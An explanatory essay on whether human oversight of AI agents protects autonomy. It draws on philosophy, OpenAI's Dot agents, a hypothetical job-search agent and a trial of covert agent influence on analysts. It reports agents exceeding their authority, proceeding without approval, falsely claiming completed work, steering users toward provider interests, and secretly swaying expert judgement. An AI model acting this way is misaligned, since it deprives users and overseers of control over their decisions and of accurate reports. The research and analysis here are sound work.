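# Can human oversight of AI protect individual and collective autonomy?

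## What are autonomy and human oversight, and why are they linked?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means the arrangements by which people monitor, check, stop, override or reverse what an AI system does. Autonomy means self-government. A person is autonomous to the extent that they can run their life by their own values and judgements. A group, such as an organisation or a democratic people, is autonomous to the extent that it can set and revise its own aims and rules. The two are now linked because people and institutions have begun to hand decisions to AI agents, which are systems that turn a goal into a plan and use tools to carry it out without instructions for each step. Some philosophers argue that handing decisions to agents erodes autonomy, and lawmakers and AI companies usually answer that a human will supervise the agent.

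On 2 December 2026, OpenAI extended one such personal agent, the Dot, to ChatGPT subscribers paying $20 a month. A Dot can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts its user has connected (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). In an example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a Dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now on sale for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. The user need not have told it to look, since OpenAI advertises Dots as finding ways to help before anyone asks. The user does approve every purchase, and can open a profile that lists what the Dot is working on, what it is monitoring and what it has finished (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*). The user has handed over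 some tedious work, and with it some judgement about which purchases to watch and how to approach the shop. Delegated discretion means handing over the judgement of how to pursue a goal as well as the work.

People call both agents like this and their users autonomous, but the word means different things in the two cases. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) list seven capacities that agents can have to varying degrees, including having goals, planning and learning from feedback. The last is autonomy, the capacity to exercise the other six more or less without outside control or intervention. This is system autonomy. Their example is a driverless taxi, which would be useless if the passenger had to specify every turn, and which must sometimes brake with no time to consult a human. They accept that this reduces human control. But the passenger still chooses the destination,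 and a passenger whose eyesight rules out driving can probably govern more of their life with the taxi than without it. A printed form has no system autonomy, yet a rigid enough form can keep a person from living as they see fit. So anyone who thinks that more independent agents make their users less autonomous has to show how.

### Accounts of personal autonomy

Philosophers agree that things like brainwashing and addiction threaten personal autonomy, but they have reached no consensus on why, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002). Most accounts require some competence, such as the ability to reason and control oneself, and some authenticity, meaning that the desires a person acts on are in some sense their own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) separates basic autonomy, the status of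 a responsible adult who can speak for themselves, from ideal autonomy, which few if any people attain. An AI agent that shops and answers email is unlikely to push an ordinary adult below the basic threshold. But it could change how far above the threshold they are in particular parts of their life, since a person can lack autonomy in one part and have it in others, like a smoker who cannot quit but may govern everything else well.

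Harry Frankfurt's 1971 account starts from the fact that people have desires about their desires. A smoker who craves a cigarette may also want not to act on the craving. Frankfurt held that people govern themselves when they act on a desire they wholeheartedly want to act on. Critics found the idea of identifying with a desire in this way ambiguous. It can mean merely admitting that one has the desire, which any addict can do, or approving of it, which is too strict because people have many traits that are plainly theirs but that they do not much like. There is also a regress, because the approval may itself be a product of manipulation and so need approval at a higher level. Gerald Dworkin's version deals with some of these problems by requiring that other people did not manipulate or deceive the person into approving. Accounts of this type are called procedural because they test how someone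 came to hold a desire and set no limits on what the desire is for. On such a view, a person may hand a great deal over to an agent and remain fully autonomous, provided they would stand by the arrangement after undistorted reflection.

Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous life takes more than a certain state of mind. It requires the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence, meaning freedom from coercion and manipulation by others. Two invented cases show what inadequate options look like. A man trapped for good in a pit has food and can choose when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, but none of his choices matters much. A woman shares a small island with a beast that hunts her, so her choices matter enormously, but all of them are about staying alive. Neither leads an autonomous life,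 however clearly they think. The number of options is therefore a poor measure of their adequacy. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) describes a demonstration in which an AI agent called a Dot detected that its user was working through dinner, checked the calendar and offered two meals with prices. Two options are plenty for a weekday dinner, but two flats might be far too few for someone choosing where to live, particularly if the search had left out the neighbourhoods they would have liked best.

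Relational accounts of autonomy start from a person's relationships with others. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar gathered several of them in a 2000 collection, *Relational Autonomy*. The label contrasts them with theories that picture the self as an atom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains. In *Relational autonomy*, Mackenzie describes these theories as concerned with both the social side of autonomy and the ways oppression can impair its development and exercise. Oppression can do this by damaging self-respect or self-trust. Someone who has learned from others that their judgement counts for nothing may reason well enough and still fail to form a point of view that is truly their own. Relational theorists disagree about how much to include in the definition of autonomy. Some hold that a person who lives under severe constraint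 lacks autonomy even if they chose that life freely. Critics reply that this rules out certain ways of life as autonomous by definition, and that it makes oppressed people look like fit objects of paternalism when the theory was meant to help them.

If relational accounts are right, depending on an AI agent is no worse in principle than depending on a teacher or a friend, and what matters is the effect of the dependence. Cavalli, in *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, goes further and treats autonomy as a process that rises and falls with a person's surroundings, which AI systems increasingly shape. Cavalli cites an experiment at Lund University in which participants picked the photograph of the face they found most attractive, and the researchers then handed them a different one. Most participants didn't notice and explained a choice they had never made. People may well keep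 better track of decisions that matter more to them, but the result is still awkward for endorsement accounts because it suggests that people can sincerely endorse an option that someone else substituted for their choice. A Dot also asks for endorsement late, since it requests approval after choosing what to propose.

### Collective autonomy

The word "autonomy", as Cavalli notes, comes from the Greek city's power to give itself its own laws, and people still use it in this political sense when a region demands autonomy and rejects the authority of outsiders. Some philosophers reserve the term for individuals, understandably, since it is unclear what it would mean for a group to have desires about its desires. But groups do have procedures for making decisions, and collective autonomy depends on whether the members can put a question on the agenda, argue about it, settle it and reopen it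 later.

In a democracy, collective autonomy means that citizens share in making the rules they live under and can change them. Rousseau tied it closely to personal autonomy. In the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's summary, he held that mastery over oneself went together with civil liberty and the ability to take part in legislation. But people can have one kind of autonomy without the other. The inhabitants of a colony may each manage their household, trade and friendships as they see fit while a ministry overseas writes all their laws. A self-governing people may also vote to leave individuals very little say over their own lives.

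Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody holds unchecked power to interfere in one's choices. Such power makes people unfree even if it is never used. A slave whose kind master never gives an order is still unfree, because the kindness could end tomorrow and the slave could do nothing about it. Laws that citizens control interfere with them without dominating them. Pettit applies the idea to private power, such as an employer's over workers, and to the state, which dominates its people unless they share control of it through elections and through courts and other channels where they can contest what officials do. Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer objected that freedom depends on the probability of interference, so a master who will almost certainly never interfere takes away almost no freedom. Pettit replies that people who depend on someone's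 goodwill for their options have to keep that goodwill, and that making interference unlikely through flattery and caution gives them only a poor sort of freedom.

Applying Pettit's test to an AI agent means identifying who can change the terms on which it operates, however well it behaves. Keverenge reported that in September 2026 OpenAI left Dots off by default for enterprise customers. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, they became available by default from 18 November unless a workspace administrator opted out. The change may have harmed nobody, and it is at most a mild case of domination, because an administrator could refuse it and a private subscriber who dislikes the company's terms can cancel. A person whose claim for public benefits goes through an AI system has neither option.

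### The forms of oversight

Forms of oversight differ mainly in when a person gets involved. In the strictest form, called human in the loop, a person must approve or make a decision before it takes effect. In the dinner demonstration, after the user picked a meal, the Dot pulled up the order details and waited for approval before placing the order. A looser form lets the system act while a person watches and can intervene. A Dot's user can follow and redirect work in progress in the Activity View, and can pause the Dot at any time. In the loosest form, a person reviews the system's actions afterward and corrects, reverses or reports them, as an auditor does when checking a sample of a month's decisions.

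People can also set limits beforehand, which determine how often these checks are used. A Dot's user can write Custom Rules that block certain actions or require approval for them. OpenAI sets other limits itself. A Dot can use only read-only tools for background research it starts unprompted, and users must always change passwords themselves. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes an intended division of labour in which users set goals, define what the agent may do alone, and keep the important decisions.

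Each form has drawbacks. Approval gives the person control over every action but requires their attention each time. Monitoring works only if the person notices a problem in time to intervene. Review afterwards works much better for a refund request, which the user can withdraw, than for an email, which the recipient may already have read. In practice, one form can also turn into another. According to the *ChatGPT Agent* entry in the AI Agent Index, a catalogue of AI agents, that earlier OpenAI product could ask its user for feedback but in some cases went ahead without a response. In those cases, a user who was watching could still monitor the agent, but one who had left the room provided neither approval nor monitoring.

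A person can also have formal authority to approve something without having control over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a person whose own motives overpower them to a president whose army dictates which legislation to approve. The president's signature is valid, but the army makes the decision. An overseer, the person who supervises an AI system, could end up in a similar position if they lack the time, knowledge or standing to refuse what the system proposes.

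People hope oversight will both stop an agent's errors and keep their decisions their own, but even an overseer with real power to refuse may achieve only one of these. Suppose someone asks a Dot to find a flat, gives it a budget and a list of requirements, and checks its suggestions carefully. They catch a wrong rent and a fraudulent listing, so no error gets through. The agent may still have decided how to trade a short commute against a quiet street without taking the person's own views on that into account. Conversely, a person can think a choice through entirely for themselves, overrule sound advice from the agent and rent a damp flat, and the mistake is then fully theirs.

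### User, overseer and affected person

A Dot's user normally also oversees it, and is usually the person whose life its actions change. This makes consumer agents a misleadingly simple case. Even there, different people can hold these roles. In one of OpenAI's examples, a Dot spots a scheduling conflict at a volunteer event and helps the organiser rearrange the shifts. The volunteers whose shifts change are affected persons, though they neither use nor oversee the agent.

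The user, the overseer and the affected person can be three different people, as in a loan decision. A loan officer, the user, might enter an application into an AI system that recommends refusing it. The bank's rules send every refusal to a credit analyst, the overseer, who can read the file and overturn the recommendation. The applicant is the affected person and may not know that the system exists. The bank can truthfully tell the public that a human oversees its lending, even though the applicant has never met the analyst and cannot instruct them. Some laws require this kind of oversight, but that requirement does not by itself give the applicant a say in the decision.

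### How oversight might protect autonomy

When the user, the overseer and the affected person are the same, oversight might protect autonomy by letting that person govern their own affairs through the agent. A Dot's user might turn down the refund request because the shop belongs to a friend, then write a rule telling the agent to leave that shop alone. The agent's later conduct reflects a value of the user's that it had no access to before. This works only to the extent that the user's judgement shapes what the agent does. The user has to understand the proposal, have some view of their own about it, and be able to redirect the agent as well as stop it. Clicking "approve" without reading meets none of these conditions, though a user might still have decided, on reflection, that they are happy not to think about price-matching.

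When the overseer and the affected person are different people, oversight can still protect the affected person's interests. The analyst who overturns a mistaken refusal gives the applicant back the sort of option Raz had in mind, one that could shape years of their life. But the applicant still has no control over the decision. They depended on the software and now depend on the analyst, so Pettit's question about unchecked power applies to both. It helps if the applicant can learn the reasons for a refusal, challenge it and oblige someone to reconsider, which is called contestability. Without it, even an applicant who is treated well depends on someone else's discretion.

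Oversight might also protect collective autonomy if the public can hold those with power over the system to account. Legislators, regulators, courts and voters can settle questions that no single applicant can, such as what a bank may count as a sign of credit risk, how many wrongful refusals are tolerable, and whether lenders should use such systems at all. To do this, they must be able to find out what the system does and to change it or end its use, but they need not look at individual decisions. This public control can be missing even when a person checks every decision, as when a caseworker carefully reviews each benefits claim against criteria that came with the software and that no elected body has discussed.

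## Does handing decisions to AI agents make a person less autonomous?

Standard lists of AI's dangers include loss of autonomy. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, describes it as people handing over key decisions and ending up disempowered, "cognitively enfeebled" or unable to shape a fulfilling life. IBM, which sells agents, has also warned that they could affect people's ability to think critically, make choices and act independently, as quoted in *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks.

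But people also hand decisions to accountants, travel agents and spouses, and hardly anyone thinks this makes them less autonomous. The following argument that AI agents are different draws together worries that philosophers and AI researchers have raised:

1. A person is autonomous to the extent that their own values and judgement settle the choices that matter in their life.
2. When a person hands a decision to an AI agent, the agent settles some of those choices, or influences how the person settles them.
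3. The agent's choices and influence often depart from what the person's own values and judgement would support.
4. The person often cannot notice these departures and correct them.
5. What the person gains by delegating does not make up for the loss.

Conclusion: handing decisions to AI agents makes a person less autonomous.

The first premise doesn't specify which choices matter. *The Battle for Autonomy in the Age of Illusions*, an essay on a site for researchers, accepts letting an agent pay a routine utility bill, but describes choosing a book and searching for a discount as small acts of agency that keep people involved in their own lives. It is hard to see why someone who hates hunting for discounts should have to keep doing it, though someone else might enjoy it as a hobby.

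Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, imagine a woman who readily approves an AI agent's suggestions for a cheaper flight and a reply to her landlord, but hesitates when it offers to negotiate her pay with her manager. They asked 289 American adults about 45 possible uses of agents. Respondents were more willing to delegate communication and travel than health or professional work, and those who worried that automating an activity would make it less fulfilling wanted less automation. The survey measured what people would like to keep, which may differ from what they need to keep to run their own lives. Still, people clearly do not treat all delegated choices alike, and an argument that counted every one as a loss of autonomy would be too broad.

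In *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the 'autonomy' of AI*, Prunkl divides autonomy into authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's beliefs and values are their own. Agency is the ability to make decisions and carry them out, which requires freedom and meaningful options. A cult member may have plenty of agency but little authenticity, while a clear-headed prisoner has authenticity but little agency. An AI agent that chooses on its user's behalf mostly affects the user's agency, while one that influences the user's own choices and values affects their authenticity.

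### Choices the user never sees

Almost any useful agent makes some choices for its user. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) points out that people give agents short, vague instructions, so the agent has to interpret the request, choose its actions and decide what to report back. Like Chai and Railton's driverless taxi, an agent would be of little use if it needed instructions for every step.

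Most of these choices are harmless, like the taxi's choice of lane. A hidden choice becomes a problem when it affects something the user cares about. An agent that books a trip might pick the cheapest flight for someone who would have paid more to take the train for the sake of the climate. The user sees a confirmation that fits the budget and may never think about the train.

How often this happens is unclear. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts and identified 4,367 that described an agent departing from its user's expectations, for example by exceeding its authority or by claiming to have done something it had not. These numbers do not give a rate, because people choose what to post, many of the posters were programmers, and users could not report departures they never discovered. In a follow-up study, 73 experienced users judged the most severe failures to be the hardest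 to notice. That is only their impression, but it makes the fourth premise, that people often cannot notice departures from their values, more plausible.

Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025), in *Autonomy by Design*, suggest that users miss such things because an AI system usually gives no sign that it has failed. A wrong output can look just like a right one, so the user cannot tell when to stop relying on the system and start checking it. By contrast, a broken shovel looks and feels broken, radiologists learn to spot when a patient has not held their breath during a scan, and pilots know by heart what to do when a warning light comes on. They count the user's inability to tell when to check an AI system as a loss of autonomy as well as of accuracy, because people can act on their own values only if they have some sense of whether their actions serve those values.

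An agent that carries out twenty steps alone gives its user even fewer chances to feel that something is off than a system that gives advice and leaves the decision to the user. A log of the steps would help the user find errors, but logs normally leave out the alternatives the agent passed over.

### Framing and ranking

An agent can also leave a decision to the user but influence it by how it presents the options. Koralus (2025), in *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, compares this to nudging, which means steering people's choices without taking any option away. For example, an employer nudges staff by enrolling them in a pension plan unless they opt out. In another of his examples, someone in a hurry orders fish and vegetables from the nearest good restaurant, which they would also have picked after long thought. If the delivery app displays a large sign about what is most popular in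 the area, they may order that instead for fear of missing out. All the options are still available, but the sign has led them to a choice they would not have made on reflection. Koralus counts a judgement as a person's own if it would stay the same when they took on a suitable range of further questions, though they need not actually go through them all.

Koralus does not think people are easily swayed. He notes that researchers have struggled to establish large framing effects, that trading experience weakens some of them, and that one reanalysis found no evidence that nudges work after correcting for journals' preference for positive results. But an agent has more means of influence than a pension form. It can tailor how it presents options to one person, in every area of their life. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes softer methods, such as warmth and gentle repetition, that can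 make a recommendation feel like the user's own idea. An agent can restrict choices as well as reframe them. If it cuts four hundred hotels to three, the user cannot book any of the others unless they already know of them.

However, ranking is not wrong in itself. A user who asks for three hotels wants the agent to leave out the rest, and Koralus accepts that people may need defaults because they would face too many decisions without them. The third premise, that the agent's influence departs from the person's values, is true when the ranking follows priorities that the user does not share and would reject if they knew about them.

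### Gradual changes in values

Buijsman and colleagues take an example from the philosopher Karlan, in which a hiring manager uses software to cut 250 applicants for a junior post to five or six. If the software is biased, she may act against her own commitment to fairness without knowing it. Her values haven't changed, and a good audit of the software would reveal the problem. Buijsman and colleagues also worry that a person's values could change. After years of using software that favours polished applications, for instance, the manager might come to believe that polish is what makes a good employee.

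Buijsman and colleagues propose that a change of values can be authentic only if the person can become aware of it, since otherwise they cannot judge whether it fits with who they are. They cite an experiment in which a slanted writing assistant shifted people's opinions, and most participants did not notice the slant. They think such changes do more lasting damage than lost skills. A person may regain a skill just by no longer using the system, but someone whose values have changed may not notice and may resist changing back.

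Delegation could also stop people from forming values. Koralus argues that people partly discover what they value by making decisions. A couple might learn only after viewing several flats that they care more about light than about space. An agent that worked from their initial preference for space would find them a large, dark flat, and they might move in without learning that light mattered more to them.

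People's values also change under the influence of friends, jobs and books, often without their noticing. Cavalli quotes the philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, who called the idea of a person outside all external influence a "philosophical fantasy". So influence alone cannot make a change inauthentic. The awareness condition avoids this objection because it requires only that the person could in principle notice the change. But many changes that an AI agent causes would also meet this condition, since a user could compare what they think now with what they wrote a year ago.

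There is also little evidence of lasting change. Buijsman and colleagues hypothesize that small shifts build up gradually, but the experiments they rely on tested people soon after they had used an AI system. If the hypothesis is right, this build-up would probably be the most serious threat that agents pose to autonomy, because the people affected would be content with the result.

### Loss of practice

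People who hand decisions to an AI agent can lose the skill of making them, because they get less practice. This loss is called deskilling. Buijsman and colleagues think it makes decision-makers less able to find and use relevant information, and less confident in their own judgement. In one study they cite, financial professionals reported knowing less about their customers, and about how to do their work unaided, as they relied more on AI. The two effects could reinforce each other, since a person who doubts their own judgement will rarely overrule an agent and so will get even less practice.

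*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a comparison between language models and satellite navigation. Satellite navigation takes over part of the work of finding the way, and language models may similarly take over part of the work of writing and reasoning. The comparison also suggests why some lost skills matter little. A driver who can no longer read a map may get to more places than before. Buijsman and colleagues concede something similar about programmers who can no longer write code unaided but write better code with an assistant.

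They understandably find the loss of autonomy in decision-making much more problematic. The driver still knows where they want to go, but someone who had lost the habit of weighing what they want from a job, a home or a medical treatment would have trouble telling an agent what to look for, or noticing that it had found the wrong thing.

### Delegation as an exercise of autonomy

Prunkl argues that delegating decisions, whether to a person or an AI system, does not mean giving up autonomy as long as the delegation is voluntary and rests on informed consent. In Prunkl's example, Sarah is unusually busy and asks her friend John to do her grocery shopping and choose what to buy. Sarah asked him freely and doesn't have to eat what he buys. AI systems can still harm autonomy, for example by manipulating people or unfairly denying them loans. But Prunkl attributes these harms mainly to how people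 use the systems, the context, and the unpredictability of some systems, rather than to the mere fact that they operate without supervision.

The example shows an ambiguity in the first premise, that autonomy depends on a person's own values and judgement settling the choices that matter. People can use their judgement to make a choice directly, or to decide who will make it and on what terms. Sarah used hers in the second way when she chose John to pick the cheese. If both ways count, handing over a decision can be a way of exercising autonomy.

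People routinely hand decisions to professional advisers. In the United States, professional rules let the client decide whether to settle a lawsuit, while the lawyer handles most of the tactics. Few clients would feel freer if they had to draft their own motions. An investor may tell a financial adviser how much risk to take and which industries to avoid, then let the adviser pick the shares. *Self++* (2026) argues that an AI agent likewise preserves its user's autonomy if it carries out a policy the user has chosen, and if the user can override, pause or redefine the task at any time.

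People can also bind themselves in advance. Koralus describes someone who stocks the fridge with care and can then decide what to eat by opening the door, whereas a fridge full of cake and champagne leads to choices they would not stand by. Frankfurt's smoker could similarly tell a shopping agent to refuse any order for cigarettes. The agent would then frustrate the craving and serve the desire the smoker wants to act on. This is a problem for the view that users should be able to change their instructions at any time, because a smoker who can cancel the rule during a craving is not bound by it. A rule that takes a day to cancel might be a fair compromise.

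An AI agent can make some people less dependent on others. A disabled person who cannot use a keyboard, or whose illness leaves them an hour of concentration a day, may depend on a relative to fill in forms, or may leave them blank. An agent that handled the forms would let them spend the hour on the decision itself and keep their private affairs from the relative. Disabled activists in the independent living movement, which emerged in the United States around 1970, have long argued that independence means controlling the help one gets, not doing without it. In Prunkl's terms, the agent would give such a person more agency, and might do so without reducing their authenticity.

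Even people with plenty of time and energy cannot decide everything. In *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, Mateescu traces delegation in organisations to limits on attention, expertise and access to information, and individuals have the same limits. Koralus thinks that someone enjoying dinner with friends has no obligation to consider whether there is a better dinner elsewhere. A person who made every choice an agent could make for them would have little time left for the choices they care about.

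### Koralus's dilemma

Koralus presents the choice of whether to use AI agents as a dilemma. People who refuse risk losing agency, by which he means the ability to act effectively, as life becomes more complicated and they compete with others who use AI. But if they do use AI agents, they risk losing autonomy, as fewer of the priorities that determine where they end up come from them. He borrows the phrase "autocomplete for life" to describe where this could lead.

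Koralus contrasts agency with autonomy, by which he means ownership of one's judgements. This is roughly what Prunkl calls authenticity, but Prunkl also counts agency as part of autonomy. On Prunkl's usage, then, refusing an agent can make a person less autonomous, just as accepting one can. This is a serious problem for the fifth premise, that the gains from delegating do not make up for the loss. The premise is false for a person who could hardly act at all without the agent, and doubtful for many others.

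The dilemma is less stark than it sounds, because people can use an agent for some decisions and not for others, and Koralus thinks better design offers a way out. But the competition he describes creates a problem for the defence of delegation. Prunkl considers a case in which Sarah has no time to shop and no choice but to ask John. Prunkl answers that people already depend on electricity and on one another and are still autonomous, so what matters is whether the dependence is legitimate and morally defensible.

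That seems right about electricity, but it means that voluntary consent cannot be the whole defence. If employers came to expect a volume of applications that only agents can produce, using an agent would be about as voluntary for job seekers as having a phone is now.

### How an agent differs from a human adviser

*A Philosophical Account of Shared Autonomy and Moral Agency* treats answerability as part of autonomy, so an AI-mediated decision compromises autonomy if it leaves no human who can explain the decision, apologise and try to put things right. A lawyer who advises a client against a settlement can do all three. An AI agent will also answer questions about what it did, but its explanation may not describe the real cause. An unhappy client can also move to a lawyer who thinks differently. A user can switch agents just as easily, but Koralus raises the possibility that models trained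 on the same data will closely resemble one another, in which case the second agent may make much the same choices as the first.

The difference in loyalty is probably more important. Lawyers and some financial advisers have a legal duty to put their clients' interests first, but the provider of an AI agent usually owes its users no duty this strict. Wheeler and colleagues note that a competent agent may still serve its provider's commercial goals. *Supporting Human Autonomy in AI Systems* similarly argues that algorithms can represent third parties' interests, although people often see them as impartial extensions of themselves.

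An agent that steers its user in ways the user would never have paid for probably serves someone else's interests as well. In Koralus's example, a health agency may confront a person with a gruesome warning when they want a soda, but hardly anyone would buy an agent that did this to them against their wishes. Human advisers can be disloyal too, particularly when they earn commission, and legislators could impose a duty of loyalty on the providers of agents. The risk of disloyalty is therefore a good objection to agents on their current terms, but it does not show that only a human could do the job.

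Consent is a harder problem for the defence. Sarah knows roughly what John will have to decide, and the worst likely outcome is a bad dinner. A person who connects an agent to their email, calendar and bank account cannot foresee most of the choices it will make over the next year. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) adds that people cannot make an informed decision to delegate if they cannot evaluate the agent's abilities and risks, and that they may give up autonomy too gradually to notice. Mateescu argues that broad acceptance of a platform's terms is therefore not enough to authorise an agent, and that users must be able to decide which activities to hand over and on what conditions, and to take the authority back.

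Defenders of delegation can reply that consent never covers every detail. A patient who agrees to a hip replacement leaves the choice of thread to the surgeon, but has not agreed to the removal of a kidney. Consent has to cover the kinds of choices that the other party will make, especially those that depend on the person's values. When a kind of choice comes up that the person did not have in mind, a good surgeon stops to ask, if there is time, and a good agent would do the same. But agents struggle to recognise when the stakes call for human judgement, according to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*.

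Users who say they are happy to hand decisions to an AI agent may still be less autonomous for it. *Situating Vulnerability* argues that a person may be entirely satisfied while an AI system gradually takes over their judgement, so "surface consent" is not evidence of autonomy. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, a theoretical paper, describes an investor whose trading agent has learned her habits so well that its trades feel like her own. She approves them all, even after the agent begins to exploit less informed traders in ways she never asked for. The paper makes predictions that researchers could test, but the case is hypothetical.

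A user's satisfaction is still some evidence of autonomy. If it counted for nothing, outsiders could declare any contented user unfree, which is the kind of paternalism that critics object to in some relational accounts of autonomy. Satisfaction should count for more if the user has seen what the agent does and had a realistic chance to do without it.

The argument that delegation erodes autonomy therefore fails as a general claim, but it may still hold in particular cases. That depends in large part on which choices the agent makes and whether the person can review or change them.

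### An agent that looks for jobs

Suppose Ana runs the office of a dental practice and wants to leave. She asks an agent to find office jobs within an hour of her home that pay at least as much as her current one, and to apply for the good ones. The agent goes through 400 adverts, sends 60 applications and gets her five interviews. Ana still decides whether to leave, which interviews to attend and which offer to accept.

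Someone who accepts the erosion argument would point to the 340 adverts Ana never saw. The agent discarded every advert that did not state a salary. This removed most of the local charities, and Ana had been half thinking of working for one. The agent ranked the rest by the chance of a reply, so dental practices filled the top of the list. After two months, she may conclude that dental practices are what she is suited for. People also learn what they want from work partly by looking for it, and Ana has done very little of the looking. In interviews she struggles to say why she applied, because she did not write the letter.

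Ana could reply that she has two children and a full-time job, and that without the agent she would have sent four applications and stayed where she was. The agent found a job at a theatre she would never have thought to search for. The last time she looked for work, she used a recruiter whom the employers paid, so the agent did not replace an adviser who was loyal only to her. She does not care who words her letters, and she can turn down every offer.

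Both accounts could be true of the same search. Ana has gained agency in Prunkl's sense because leaving is now a realistic option. But she has lost some control over where she might go, which matters because the choice between a charity and a dental practice depends on her values. Counting the choices she has handed over would not help her much, since the agent may have made thousands about search terms and file formats that she would never want to make herself.

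The obvious way to supervise the agent is to approve each application before it goes out. This would catch a wrong phone number or an invented qualification, but Ana could approve all sixty without learning about the charities. To keep the choices that depend on her values, she would have to see other things as well:

| Choice | Who settles it now | What Ana's supervision would have to reach |
|---|---|---|
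| What makes a job good | The agent, within her limits on pay and travel | The trade-offs, before the search and again after the first results |
| Which adverts to discard | The agent | The rules it used, and a sample of the discarded adverts |
| How to present her career | The agent, working from her old CV | The main wording, and anything about her health, her family or gaps in her employment |
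| Who receives her details | The agent | The list of employers, before anything goes out |
| Which employers appear first | The agent and perhaps its provider | Whether employers pay for a higher place |

This need not take longer than reading sixty letters. Ana could look through twenty discarded adverts and answer a few questions about what she would give up for a shorter journey or more interesting work. She might also write one or two applications herself, which would help her practise for the interviews and perhaps work out what she wants to say. If she finds the agent dropped the charities, she can change the rule and have it search again, though she cannot take back applications employers have already read.

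Ana cannot supervise the employer's side of the process. The hiring manager may be using software like the program that cut 250 applicants to five or six. Then Ana's agent is writing for another machine to read, and Ana and the manager are each choosing from a shortlist that software drew up. If the employer's software rejects her because of a gap in her employment, she will not find that out by checking her own agent's work. She would need the employer to explain the decision and give her a way to challenge it.

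## What do experiments show about people's judgement when they work with AI?

Ana decided whether to leave her job, while her agent made choices along the way that affected where she could end up. Much professional work with AI agents follows the same pattern. *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, published a randomised trial that tested this assumption on professional analysts.

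### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

For *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin recruited 50 specialists in causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with whether one thing causes another. Each specialist worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. They had to estimate how much an advisory service helped the farms in a fictional cooperative, then recommend extending or ending the service.

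*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) describes four choices the analysts had to make to reach a recommendation. They could measure productivity by crop yield per hectare or by yield relative to operating cost. They could compare the results of enrolled farms and other farms, adjusting for other differences between them, or compare how much each group's results had changed over time. They could estimate the benefit for all the cooperative's members or only for enrolled farms. And they could count every farm equally or give more weight to farms that produced more. A competent analyst could have defended either option in each case.

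For each analyst and each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and another coin flip decided which final recommendation it would favour. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a detailed German account of the trial, the agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly for its side and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way. The analysts did not know that the agent had an assigned side, and none of them guessed.

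The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time. If they had ignored the agent, they would have done so about half the time.

KIberblick reports that the agent stated its position before the analyst had taken one in 77% of the decisions, and that in 39% the analyst neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. When analysts had already taken a position and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time. Herdağdelen and colleagues estimate that the agent's disagreement raised the probability of switching by 53 percentage points.

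The effect on the final recommendation was smaller. Analysts were 17 percentage points more likely to recommend extending the service when the agent favoured doing so. If the agent's side made no difference, a gap at least that large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want that figure to be below 5%. So the trial did not establish that the agent directly influenced the recommendation.

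The agent may still have influenced the recommendation indirectly. Knowing only which sides the agent took on the four earlier choices, Herdağdelen and colleagues could correctly predict 82% of the recommendations. Always guessing the more common recommendation would have been right 61% of the time. They had not planned this analysis, and because it covered only about 50 recommendations, the pattern could be weaker in a new sample. But the pattern is plausible, because the four choices affect how large the service's benefit appears, and an analyst who finds a large benefit will normally recommend extending the service.

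After the task, the analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer.

The 15% figure suggests that a manager who read the analysts' written justifications would rarely have learned that an agent had argued for their choices. It is weaker evidence that the analysts themselves didn't know how much the agent had influenced them. Someone who has to justify a statistical method will normally explain why it suits the data, and may see no reason to add who suggested it. An analyst could therefore have left the agent out while knowing that the idea came from it.

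### Influence without error

Most research on how people use AI advice involves questions with right answers, so researchers can count how often people accept bad advice or reject good advice. This trial could not do that because neither option was wrong. Two reports could have reached opposite recommendations because their authors' agents had argued for different options, and a reviewer who checked all the code and arithmetic could have found nothing to correct and approved both. The trial therefore measured whose judgement settled the analysis, a question about autonomy, without also measuring accuracy.

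On Koralus's test, a judgement is a person's own if it would stay the same under a suitable range of further questions. Many of these judgements would probably have been different if the agent had argued equally well for the other side, which suggests that they were not people's own. That is a more serious problem than influence alone, since a judgement can be heavily influenced and still survive a good argument against it.

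A more relaxed reading of the trial is that an analyst who has no preference between two sound methods may sensibly take the agent's suggestion, just as Sarah let John pick the cheese. This is plausible for some of the choices, but less so for the weighting of farms. If an analyst gives more weight to farms that produce more, a service that helps large farms and does little for small ones will look better. Members of a real cooperative might disagree strongly about whether that was fair. They would expect the analyst to have thought about it, and would lose something if a coin flip had decided it, even if the analyst didn't mind.

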